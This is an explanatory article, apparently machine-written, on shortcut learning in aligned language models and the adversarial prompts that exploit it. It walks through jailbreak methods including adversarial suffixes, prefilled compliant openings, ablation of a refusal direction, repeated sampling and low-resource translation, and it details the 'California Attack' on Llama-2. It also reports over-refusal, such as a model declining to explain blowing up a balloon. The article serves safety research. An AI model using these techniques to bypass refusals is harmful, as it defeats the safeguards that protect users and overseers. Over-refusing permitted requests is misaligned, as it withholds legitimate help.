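# Heuristic shortcuts in aligned language models and the adversarial prompts that exploit them

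## What a shortcut is and how a chat model's refusals are studied

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, then train it further to be helpful, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. A model with this further training is called an aligned model.

An aligned model will usually refuse to explain how to break into a house, but the refusal alone does not show what in the request triggered it. The trigger may have been the harm itself, or it may have been a word, a position in the text or a sentence form that tended to accompany harm in the training examples. A feature that accompanies harm in this way is a cue, and an internal rule that reacts to the cue instead of the harm is a shortcut. The rule works as long as the cue and the harm occur together.

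When a request contains the cue but is harmless, or is harmful but lacks the cue, the model makes mistakes. It refuses the harmless request, which is called over-refusal, and answers the harmful one. An adversarial prompt is an input that someone has written, or optimised by computer, to make a model behave in ways its training should have prevented. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that obtains content the model would otherwise refuse to provide. Many jailbreaks exploit shortcuts, but others exploit something else, and it takes some care to distinguish them.

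### Where refusals come from

After the first round of training, a model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later rounds, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model produced the right name, but its text then drifted to senators, gambling law and a convention on plant breeding.

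Supervised fine-tuning trains such a model to answer requests. The training data are pairs of a request and a good response, and training adjusts the network's weights (its numerical parameters) to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of the response more probable. For a request x and a response y, training minimises the sum over t of −log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)), where y_t is the response's t-th token. When the request is harmful, the paired response is a refusal, so the model learns to refuse by imitation.

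Preference training instead uses pairs of responses to the same request, with the better response in each pair labelled. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes training a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

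Training a model to imitate example responses can account for most of the reduction in its unsafe answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B Instruct gave unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The rate was 39.0% before any of this training and 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It rose again with preference training and was 3.9% in the finished model. Safety examples are a small part of the training data. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the OLMo 3 recipe, fine-tuning uses 2.1 million examples and preference training another 150,000 pairs. One of the safety sets contributes 10,957 of the fine-tuning examples, about half a percent.

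Neither method contains a definition of harm. The loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the responses in the data. Two internal rules that yield the same probabilities on those examples have the same loss, even if one detects harm and the other detects only a particular word.

### Shortcut learning before chat models

Shortcut learning is a problem older than chatbots. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data and fail on data that differ systematically from it. Its simplest demonstration is a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The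 network easily sorted new pictures with the same positions, but it did no better than guessing once the experimenters moved the shapes, because it had been sorting by location.

At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person assumes shape is the intended rule, but nothing in the data favors it over the other two, and all three rules would do equally well on a test set with the same regularities.

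Geirhos and colleagues attribute the learning of shortcuts to the usual training algorithm, which favours simple functions, and to the usual loss, which provides little signal for further learning once a simple predictor works. More data rarely helps, because large datasets also contain systematic regularities. Geirhos and colleagues also connect shortcuts to adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. On their account, these changes alter patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people don't use, so shortcuts explain at least part of the vulnerability to adversarial examples.

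The best early example in language is *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). The researchers suspected that models that judge whether one sentence implies another were using three shortcuts. The broadest is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The other two are narrower and apply when the second sentence is a continuous piece of the first or a complete grammatical unit of it. In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them by adding a shortcut about negation.

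McCoy and colleagues then wrote test sentences on which the rules give wrong answers. Four models that had scored well on the ordinary test mostly fell below 10% accuracy, where random guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of them, got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as a judge calling a lawyer and a lawyer calling a judge. In other research, BERT had done well on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects, so the information was very probably available inside the network, but the fine-tuned model did not use it for this task.

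Adding 30,000 training examples built like the test sentences, equal to about 8% of the original training set, fixed most of the failures. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, the fix carried over to only some of them. For example, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that support the conclusion when these were left out. The added data still contained passive sentences that don't support the conclusion, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive sentence never supports the conclusion.

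### A toy refusal rule

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training requests, 500 harmful and 500 harmless. A certain word appears in all the harmful requests and in 10 of the harmless ones. The rule "refuse if the word is present" handles all the harmful requests and 490 of the harmless ones correctly, for an accuracy of 99%. A rule that recognised harm would score 100%, but the two rules give different results only on the 10 harmless requests that contain the word.

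The rule will also score 99% on a test set from the same source. But it will refuse none of the harmful requests if they are reworded to avoid the word, and it will refuse any harmless request that contains it.

Suppose the developer notices the over-refusal and adds 490 more harmless requests that contain the word. The rule's accuracy on the enlarged set drops to 990 out of 1,490, or 66%, so training now strongly favors a better rule. But every harmful example in the set still contains the word, so "refuse if the word is present and the purpose looks bad" would fit all the examples, and the reworded attack would still work. To prevent that, the developer needs to know which word the rule depends on and add harmful requests that lack it.

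Real refusals are messier, but they show signs of the same pattern. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a reasoning model during reinforcement learning for safety. For the first 40 steps, its reward rose quickly, and so did the drop in safety when the experimenters removed the standard formatting around the request. From step 40 to 100, that drop shrank while over-refusal kept rising. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a shift from formatting cues to sensitive words, which the curves are consistent with but don't prove. After step 100, the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal had become weak.

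### Three faults that look alike

People use "shortcut" loosely for any safeguard that breaks easily. At least three separate faults hide under the word.

A model may react to the wrong cue, as in the toy example. In *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a model fine-tuned on ordinary safety examples declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that some models treat grammatical form as a sign of subject matter. These models answer "France" to a nonsense string that has the same grammar as a question about where Paris is.

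A safeguard may also detect harm well enough but act on it in only one place. The standard example is shallow alignment, where safety training mostly changes the first few words of the answer, so a model that begins with a compliant opening tends to keep complying.

A bottleneck is a small internal site through which a behaviour must pass, whether or not the cue feeding it is reliable. In several chat models, refusal depends heavily on one direction, a vector in the space of the network's internal activity whose strength tracks a concept or behaviour. A model that recognised harm perfectly but signalled it through a single such direction would pass every rewording test, yet a person able to edit the network could still switch its refusals off.

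These faults need different repairs. Counterexamples help when a model relies on the wrong cue, but they do little for a safeguard that covers only the first five words of a response. In that case the model needs practice recovering from a bad start. Counterexamples also don't add a backup when refusal depends on a single bottleneck. A model can have all three faults, and an attack may exploit more than one, so a successful jailbreak is poor evidence of which fault allowed it.

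### Looking inside

Current chat models are almost all transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens and keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its own output to them:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. It assigns a weight to each position it can read from and passes on a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

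A conversation reaches the model as one text. The chat template, a set of fixed tokens, marks who is speaking and where the model's answer begins. Some of these tokens come between the request and the answer, so attention heads can gather information about the request there before the model produces its first word. Since the template surrounds nearly every safety example in training, the model can also learn to use the template itself as a cue.

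Researchers have four main ways of finding out what goes on in between.

- Probing means training a simple classifier to predict a label, say harmful or harmless, from the network's internal activity.
- Ablation removes something and checks what changes. The experimenter sets a head's output to zero or to its average, or deletes a direction from the residual stream. For a direction r of length 1, that means replacing each vector x with x − (x·r)r.
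- In activation patching, the experimenter copies an internal activation from one run into another, for instance from a harmful request into a matched harmless one, and checks whether the model now refuses.
- Attention knockout stops chosen positions from reading other chosen positions, which tests whether information has to travel by that route. Liu and colleagues do something close to it during training, when they block attention to the template tokens and train the model to give the same safe answer anyway.

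Probing is the only purely correlational method. A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests shows that the model contains information that distinguishes them, but BERT's trouble with subjects and objects suggests that a model may not use such information. The probe may also be detecting something other than harm. A "harm" probe trained on the toy data could reach 99% accuracy by detecting the word.

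Ablation, patching and knockout intervene in the computation, so they give evidence about causes, but only for the model and prompts tested. Deleting a component can damage the network generally, so a convincing ablation removes refusals and leaves other abilities intact. If the deletion has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the component plays no role, since another component may compensate for its loss. In patching, if the two requests differ in both harm and the cue word, a successful patch shows where the model carries the difference but not which difference it is. Researchers can also mistake the site that produces a refusal for the site that recognises harm, because ablation at a bottleneck will stop refusals even if all the errors of interest happen upstream.

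### What the attacker controls

An ordinary user of a chat service controls only the prompt. Some programming interfaces also allow prefilling, where the user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model generates the rest. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can prefill its answers and can also, among other things, perform ablation and further fine-tuning. Commercial services may add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless, which an attacker must also get past.

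An attack can require more access to build than to use. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request to prevent refusal. The search commonly relies on a model's weights, but it produces plain text, which the attacker can try on a different model through the ordinary chat window. Ablating a direction produces no text that can be reused this way. It gives strong evidence of a bottleneck, but on its own it gives little evidence of what a user who can only type prompts could do.

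### Reading an attack success rate

Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which it gets an answer that a judge classes as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates are invalid because the studies differ in what counts as success, which requests they use or what the attacker may do.

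The number of tries strongly affects an attack's reported success rate. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 90 tries give about a 60% chance and 392 tries about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, an automated suffix search, on the same Llama 2 model. The 89% was based on the best of 392 answers per request, while the 31% was based on one answer per request.

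Repeating a harmful request can succeed even without an adversarial prompt. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording. When the model answered each request once, none of the three judges counted any successes. When it answered each request 100 times, a judge model counted success on 50% of the requests and a phrase list counted 100%, though some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

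That phrase list is a very weak test because any answer without stock refusal wording counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues also tried translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, this attack's success rate was 96.0% by the phrase list and 2.7% by the judge model. The researchers read 50 answers selected from one of the models and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

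Better judges still make errors, and the errors do not cancel out. If the true success rate is a, the average measured rate is (share of real successes the judge catches) × a + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − a). For a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures, a true rate of 60% is measured as 58%, which is a small error, but a true rate of 5% is measured as 14%. The relative error is largest at low rates, which are the rates a good defence should produce.

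Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges on 400 human-labelled answers and found that HarmBench, a widely used classifier, was correct on 88.3%. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels and found the same classifier's accuracy as low as 45% in one condition, on a balanced set where guessing would give 50%. Part of the gap comes from the choice of answers. Mu's set included plain refusals, which are easy to score, while Schwinn and colleagues excluded the easy cases by labelling only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Their figure is not a fair measure of judges in general, but it fits attacks that generate thousands of answers and keep whichever one a judge flags, since that procedure selects for the judge's mistakes. They advise collecting several flagged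 answers per request before concluding that the model has failed.

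## The forbidden word in Llama-2 and the California Attack

Anyone can check whether a model has obeyed a rule against using a single word by looking for that word in its answer. *Forbidden Facts*, a workshop paper that Wang and colleagues released in December 2023, used such a rule to study Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open-weight chat model from Meta. The researchers told the model to complete a true statement without using a certain word. When that word was the correct completion, the model could not obey both instructions.

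The task is a harmless stand-in for a safety rule. Forbidding a model to state a fact sets truthfulness against obedience, much as a harmful request sets its training to be helpful against its training to refuse. The task has the advantage that researchers can measure the outcome as the probability of one word.

Each fact appears in two prompts. For one fact, the model has to complete the statement "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". In the competing version, the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the user's message) forbids the word "California". In the non-competing version, it forbids a wrong answer, so the model is free to answer correctly. On average, forbidding the right answer rather than a wrong one cut the odds of a correct answer (the probability of giving it divided by the probability of not giving it) more than 1,000-fold. The researchers wanted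 to know which parts of the network cause that drop.

### Splitting the network into 1,057 parts

Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one feed-forward block, or MLP. That makes 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs. Adding the initial embedding, the vector that represents a token before any layer has worked on it, gives 1,057 components. The residual stream at the last position is simply the sum of what they wrote there, so

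next-word probabilities = softmax(W · LayerNorm(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₅₇))

where rᵢ is the output of component i. LayerNorm rescales the sum, W converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. However the model works out that a word is off limits, the result has to reach the answer through some of these 1,057 vectors.

First-order patching measures how much each one matters. The experimenter runs both versions of a prompt, takes the sum from the non-competing run, swaps in one component's output from the competing run and recomputes only the last step. If a is the correct answer, n the non-competing prompt and c the competing one, then

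effect of component i = logit P(a | rᵢ(c) + Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ(n)) − logit P(a | Σⱼ rⱼ(n))

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A negative effect means that the component suppresses the correct answer when the system prompt forbids it. The researchers averaged the effects over the dataset and ranked the components.

The researchers used log-odds because plain probabilities hide large changes near 0 and 1. Going from 99% to 99.9999% looks like a small change, but it multiplies the odds by about 10,000 and requires a large shift in the network's internal scores. Changes in log-odds also add up when components act independently, as these did to some extent.

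The method has a built-in blind spot. Since the other components keep their old outputs, it credits those that write the suppression into the final sum and gives none to earlier ones that may have worked out which word the prompt forbids. (Attribution graphs, a later technique, try to trace those earlier steps too.)

Together, 35 components reproduced the full suppression effect. An earlier abstract of *Forbidden Facts* gave the number as 41. Of the 35, 28 were heads (under 3% of the model's heads) and 7 were MLPs (more than a fifth of its MLPs). The researchers set the MLPs aside because there was little earlier work on how to analyze the parts of one. Partway through the project, they found that their analysis software had been converting Llama-2 incorrectly. The fault was easy to miss because the converted model still wrote coherent text. Rerunning the experiments with fixed code gave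 essentially the same results.

The 28 heads differed in which words they attended to and in what they wrote after attending to them, so no single description covered the group. Other components had the opposite effect and consistently made the forbidden word more likely.

### Heads that suppress the wrong word

To enforce the ban properly, a head has to attend to the forbidden word and lower that word's score. Some of the strongest heads lowered the score of whatever they attended to, so they worked correctly only when they attended to the right word, which they didn't always do. The researchers searched exhaustively for the token embeddings that would draw the most attention from these heads, and used the results to design prompts in which a head would suppress a word that wasn't forbidden.

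The paired prompts alone could not have revealed this fault, because only the competing version mentions the correct answer in the system prompt, and that version also forbids the answer. A prompt that mentions the correct answer without forbidding it is needed to tell whether the model is reacting to the ban or to the mention.

The California Attack is a prompt of that kind. The system prompt initially forbids a word other than "California", and the model correctly completes the Golden Gate Bridge statement with "California". The attacker then adds "from California" to the system prompt. This doesn't change the rule, so "California" is still a permitted answer, but its probability falls from 96.3% to 17.7%.

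That is a drop in the odds from about 26 to 1 to about 0.22 to 1, or roughly 120-fold. The researchers then repaired the attacked run piece by piece, patching in the outputs that selected components produce without the two words.

| Condition | Probability of "California" | Odds | Share of the log-odds drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 96.3% | 26 | – |
| Two words added | 17.7% | 0.22 | 0% |
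| One head patched | 37.3% | 0.59 | 21% |
| Three heads patched | 59.9% | 1.5 | 40% |
| Three heads and four MLPs patched | 94.3% | 16.5 | 91% |

Seven of the 1,057 components, three heads and four MLPs, therefore account for nearly all of the damage. Measured in probability, the three heads seem to repair more than half of it, but in log-odds they repair 40%, and the four MLPs add another 51 percentage points. The MLPs may just be amplifying what the heads wrote earlier, or they may have a similar fault of their own. The attack came from studying heads, the only components the researchers had an explanation for.

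The attack makes the model avoid a word it is allowed to say, so it is not a jailbreak. The nearest equivalent in a safety setting is over-refusal. A head that misses the real forbidden word would cause the opposite error, in which the model says that word, but the California figures don't measure how often this happens.

The same attack worked on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, and the researchers designed other prompts that exploited similar faults in both models. They found none for the 70-billion-parameter version, but said they had not made a concerted effort, partly because the model was awkward to run and their software barely supported it. They also found none for two versions of ChatGPT, whose internals they could not inspect. They suggested that larger models may implement the rule more cleanly. The 70-billion-parameter model had 34 suppressing components, almost the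 same number as the small one, so the counts don't settle the matter. The attack on the small model depended on a close look at its heads, so the failure of a lighter search without that step is weak evidence that the large model has no such fault.

### Whether the behaviour has a simple explanation

The researchers concluded pessimistically that word suppression in Llama-2 might be computationally irreducible, Stephen Wolfram's term for systems that have no description shorter than running them step by step. They offered the attack as evidence. A faithful explanation would have to cover this quirk and where it came from, and presumably many other quirks.

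A reader objected, in the comments on an online essay about the project, that the attack supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers had looked inside the model, found a heuristic, and correctly predicted that a certain kind of prompt would break it, which is what a successful explanation should let researchers do.

The researchers agreed that they understood the model if understanding means predicting some non-trivial part of its behaviour. They had meant something stricter, a description that always gives the model's most likely next word and fits in a 100-page paper. They doubted that anyone could write one, because the attack was finicky and they knew of no compact rule for when it worked. They also said that the reader had relied on an incorrect passage in the paper, which stated that the heads preferentially attended to correct answers. The revised paper gives the account above,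 in which a search over embeddings found the words that attracted the heads' attention.

The attack was finicky. The attacked model answered "Bay" on a commercial hosting site and "San Francisco" on the researchers' own machines. The researchers thought the model was falling back on its second most likely answer, which fit their own copy, but they could not get the two copies to match. With a different forbidden word, the hosted copy also answered "San Francisco". They could predict that "California" would become less likely, but not reliably what would replace it.

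The reader has the stronger argument about the attack itself, because an adversarial example doesn't measure complexity. The word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues found in BERT fits in one sentence, yet it is easy to write many counterexamples to it. The unpredictable details are better evidence for the researchers' view, but still weak, since the project stopped after examining the strongest heads and left the MLPs unexplained. The researchers acknowledged that irreducibility is notoriously hard to prove and called the idea a conjecture.

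Another reader pointed out that banning a word like "California" is an odd request. Llama-2 had probably seen few like it in training, so its rule might be a by-product of a mechanism that developed for something else. The researchers answered that most requests to language models are unnatural in this sense. Both could be right, and there is a good candidate for the mechanism.

### Suppression heads in other models

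Two months before the Llama-2 work, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) described a head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with no chat training and no rules to follow, that also lowers the score of whatever word it attends to. For example, earlier components may predict that "All's fair in love and" will continue with "love", a word that has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely.

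The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to calculate how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change the scores of all tokens. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own score was among the ten that fell most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text. The head is also useful because it corrects the model's tendency to repeat words with too much confidence.

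The California Attack's two extra words put "California" into the context when the model is about to say it. A copy-suppression head fires under those conditions even without a ban. Llama-2's chat training may have adapted such heads to enforce bans, in which case they would still respond to their old trigger. This is speculation, since evidence of such a head in GPT-2 Small doesn't show that Llama-2 has one, but it would explain why merely mentioning the word has so much effect.

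Suppression heads form before any chat training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Each test sentence mentioned one name twice and another once, and the correct continuation was the name mentioned once. At one point early in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name only 31.7% of the time, worse than guessing, even as its general language prediction kept improving. Heads that copied the repeated name were already active, but the head that would later suppress it gave that name less than 1% of its attention. In models of three sizes, transplanting the suppression head's mature weights into the early checkpoint recovered between 35% and 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

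Attention heads that only suppress may be uncommon. When a model lists several answers to one question, it has to recall new answers and avoid repeating old ones. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that most attention heads contribute moderately to both tasks. That finding fits the varied set of 28 heads in Llama-2 better than it fits the idea of dedicated components for enforcing bans.

### Why a ban works on one prompt and fails on another

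*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), the closest later study of forbidden words, reaches a different conclusion about the heads. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The best predictor of failure was P₀, the word's probability when it isn't forbidden. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. A fitted curve gives the chance of a violation as σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), though individual prompts vary widely around it.

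Rana found that the model attended to the forbidden word more than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. The first version of the paper had not checked the successes, and the revised version drops attention as an explanation for the failures. Failures and successes differed more in the MLPs. On prompts with a high P₀, the last layer's MLP raised the forbidden word's score by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention in that layer lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2, respectively.

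So the MLPs that the Llama-2 researchers set aside may matter at least as much as the heads. But Rana averaged attention over all the heads in a layer, which could hide a few faulty ones. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, disabled heads one at a time. A ban sometimes makes the forbidden word more likely, and they found that 15 to 20 of more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of this rebound. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers in layers 12 to 17. In Qwen, the effect of the ban appeared only in the last third of the network. The studies used different models and methods. Disabling a head also changes everything downstream of it, whereas Rana measured what reaches the final position.

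Even a ban that works does not remove the concept from the network. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained probes to detect a forbidden concept in Llama-3.1-8B and kept only the answers that avoided it. The probes still detected the concept more strongly than when the prompt never raised it, even when the ban only described the concept without naming it. Average attention to the forbidden words was slightly lower under a ban than when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, but this average hides a few middle-layer heads that attended to those words more under a ban, the strongest of them in layer 14.

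Newer models can follow this kind of rule quite well under ordinary conditions. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models play the word game Taboo in Italian, describing a target word without using five related words or their derivatives. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the rule on 97.4% of the cards when it reasoned before answering and on 72.2% when it did not. Google's much smaller Gemma 3 4B followed it on 91.2%. When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, the models avoided them on only 24.7% to 34.0% of the cards. None of the prompts was adversarial, and the scoring did not measure whether the models also avoided words they were allowed to use.

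Candussio and colleagues also tried enforcing the rule by setting the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero. Gemma's score rose to 98.5%, and almost all the remaining errors were cases in which it revealed the target word. The filter sometimes blocked an allowed word that shared a root with a forbidden one, but a developer can read the filter's code to see why. When the researchers pushed Gemma's internal activity away from the forbidden concepts without telling it the rule, it followed the rule on only 55.7% of the cards. The filter, however, relies on Taboo's list of forbidden words, and no such list exists for harmful content.

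### When the system prompt and the user disagree

A ban on a word usually comes from the developer's system prompt, and a user's request may conflict with it. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt that required at least ten sentences and a user message that required fewer than five. The wording of an instruction mattered more than its place in the conversation. In about 26% of these prompts, the two instructions pushed the first word of the answer in opposite directions, and the system prompt prevailed in only about 11% of those cases. When both instructions came from the user and one cited the practice of most professionals, that one prevailed in about 72% of such conflicts.

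Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 kinds of conflict and found that they followed the system prompt between 10% of the time, for Llama-3.1-8B, and 96%. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations before it began its answer predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy. Knowing only the type of conflict and the wording style already gave 80%, so the probe added 17 percentage points.

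Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to change the result by adding a direction to the residual stream while the model wrote. On four of the conflicts, adding the average of four probe directions raised obedience to the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes as a probe raised it only to 15.6%. All 41 conflicts concern matters like format, language and style, so it is unclear whether a safety rule would behave the same way.

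The nearest parallel to "from California" comes from models given extra training to keep the system and user roles apart. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat the system prompt as instructions and everything from the user as data. This raised the share of attacks the model resisted in one set from 10% to 90%. But the model's answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the system and user texts, so it had evidently been recognising the kinds of task that usually appeared in system prompts. Training on swapped examples reduced that problem and raised resistance on another set of attacks from 33% to 96%.

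The repaired model had also learned to give special authority to whatever stood closest to the start. When Wang and colleagues put a harmless general sentence before the main instruction in the system prompt, the model's accuracy on a simple password-checking test under attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same sentence after the instruction did much less damage. To test whether the content mattered, they replaced the sentence with empty filler, and in a separate test they changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place, without altering the text. Both changes caused the same failure.

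Training on examples with filler at the start also reduced this fault, but Wang and colleagues expected the patching to continue indefinitely because each new training set would bring a new shortcut. They preferred to give the model a better cue by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system text and the user text, in both training and use. The gap makes the boundary visible at every token, whatever the text contains, and it made the separation of roles substantially more robust. Llama-2's suppressing heads had no comparable signal to mark which word in the system prompt was forbidden.

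## Refusals that depend on their first few words

Llama-2's ban on a single word failed when attention heads reacted to the wrong word. Its refusals of harmful requests are also vulnerable because they depend heavily on how the answer begins.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this weakness shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They define alignment as shallow when safety training has changed the model's next-token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Other researchers had already noticed that chat training affects the early tokens most. Qi and colleagues connected this pattern to safety and used it to explain several attacks that look unrelated.

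### A refusal one token deep

A language model computes the probability of an answer one token at a time. For a harmful request x and a harmful answer h with n tokens,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Safety training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero by making the probability of its first token zero, while the probability of the rest given that token stays at 1. Such a model would never begin the harmful answer by itself, so it would pass any test that sent it harmful requests and read the replies. But anyone who supplied the first token by prefilling it would get the rest of the answer every time.

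Real models are less extreme. To find out how close they come, Qi and colleagues first measured how Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. It opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then prefilled similar phrases in the answers of the base model, Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. Without a prefill, the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. The rate fell to 14.4% with "I apologize" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the longer phrase cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to comply.

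So a developer could get almost all the measurable safety of a chat model just by making a few opening phrases more likely. The existence of a shortcut doesn't show that training took it, so the researchers also compared aligned and base models token by token. They collected harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave both models each request along with the first k − 1 tokens of its harmful answer, and measured how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token were:

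D_k = Σ_v P_aligned(v) × log [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and the partial answer. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama and Gemma, it was far larger over the first few tokens than later. Deep into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted much the same words as a model with no safety training.

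Prefilling exploits this dependence directly by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, but the attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first five tokens account for most of the increase, as expected if the protection is concentrated there. The rate had little room to rise beyond 57%, since even the base model gave harmful answers to only 68.6% of the requests.

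Fine-tuning can also remove the protection quickly. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four weight updates and to 87.9% after six. Its predictions for the first few tokens changed the most.

### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this dependence to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, example answers to harmful requests refuse from the first word, because people don't naturally write answers that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's own answers. Once the language model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that the reward model could penalise.

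This account is plausible but incomplete. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs that can include a whole harmful answer, so training does cover the later tokens of those answers. The account also doesn't explain why the later tokens of the refusals have so little effect on the model, even though the loss includes all of them.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute both to what they call autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. Once a refusal has started, the base model can already predict most of the rest, so training on the later tokens changes it little.

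Their formal assumption is that for any small number ε, there is a position t_c in each response y after which the base model is nearly certain of every next token:

P_base(y_(t+1) | x, y₁ … y_t) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

The same must be true of harmful answers as of refusals. The effect on training follows from the loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the correct token. The gradient of this loss with respect to the token's score before softmax is P − 1. Training therefore pushes the score up with a strength of 0.99 when P is 0.01, but only 0.01 when P is 0.99.

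Lyu and colleagues show that under their assumption, the gradient of the late predictions with respect to the network's weights is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a bound on how strongly the weights can affect the scores. Their theorem extends this from one update to many. If the updates are small enough, the late predictions stay close to the base model's, so the late gradients stay small and further updates change those predictions little. Training therefore changes the opening of the refusal, and the base model continues it consistently. The result applies to both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

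The theorem's assumption has only partial empirical support. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They note that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do equally well, and they present the result as support for only a soft version of the assumption.

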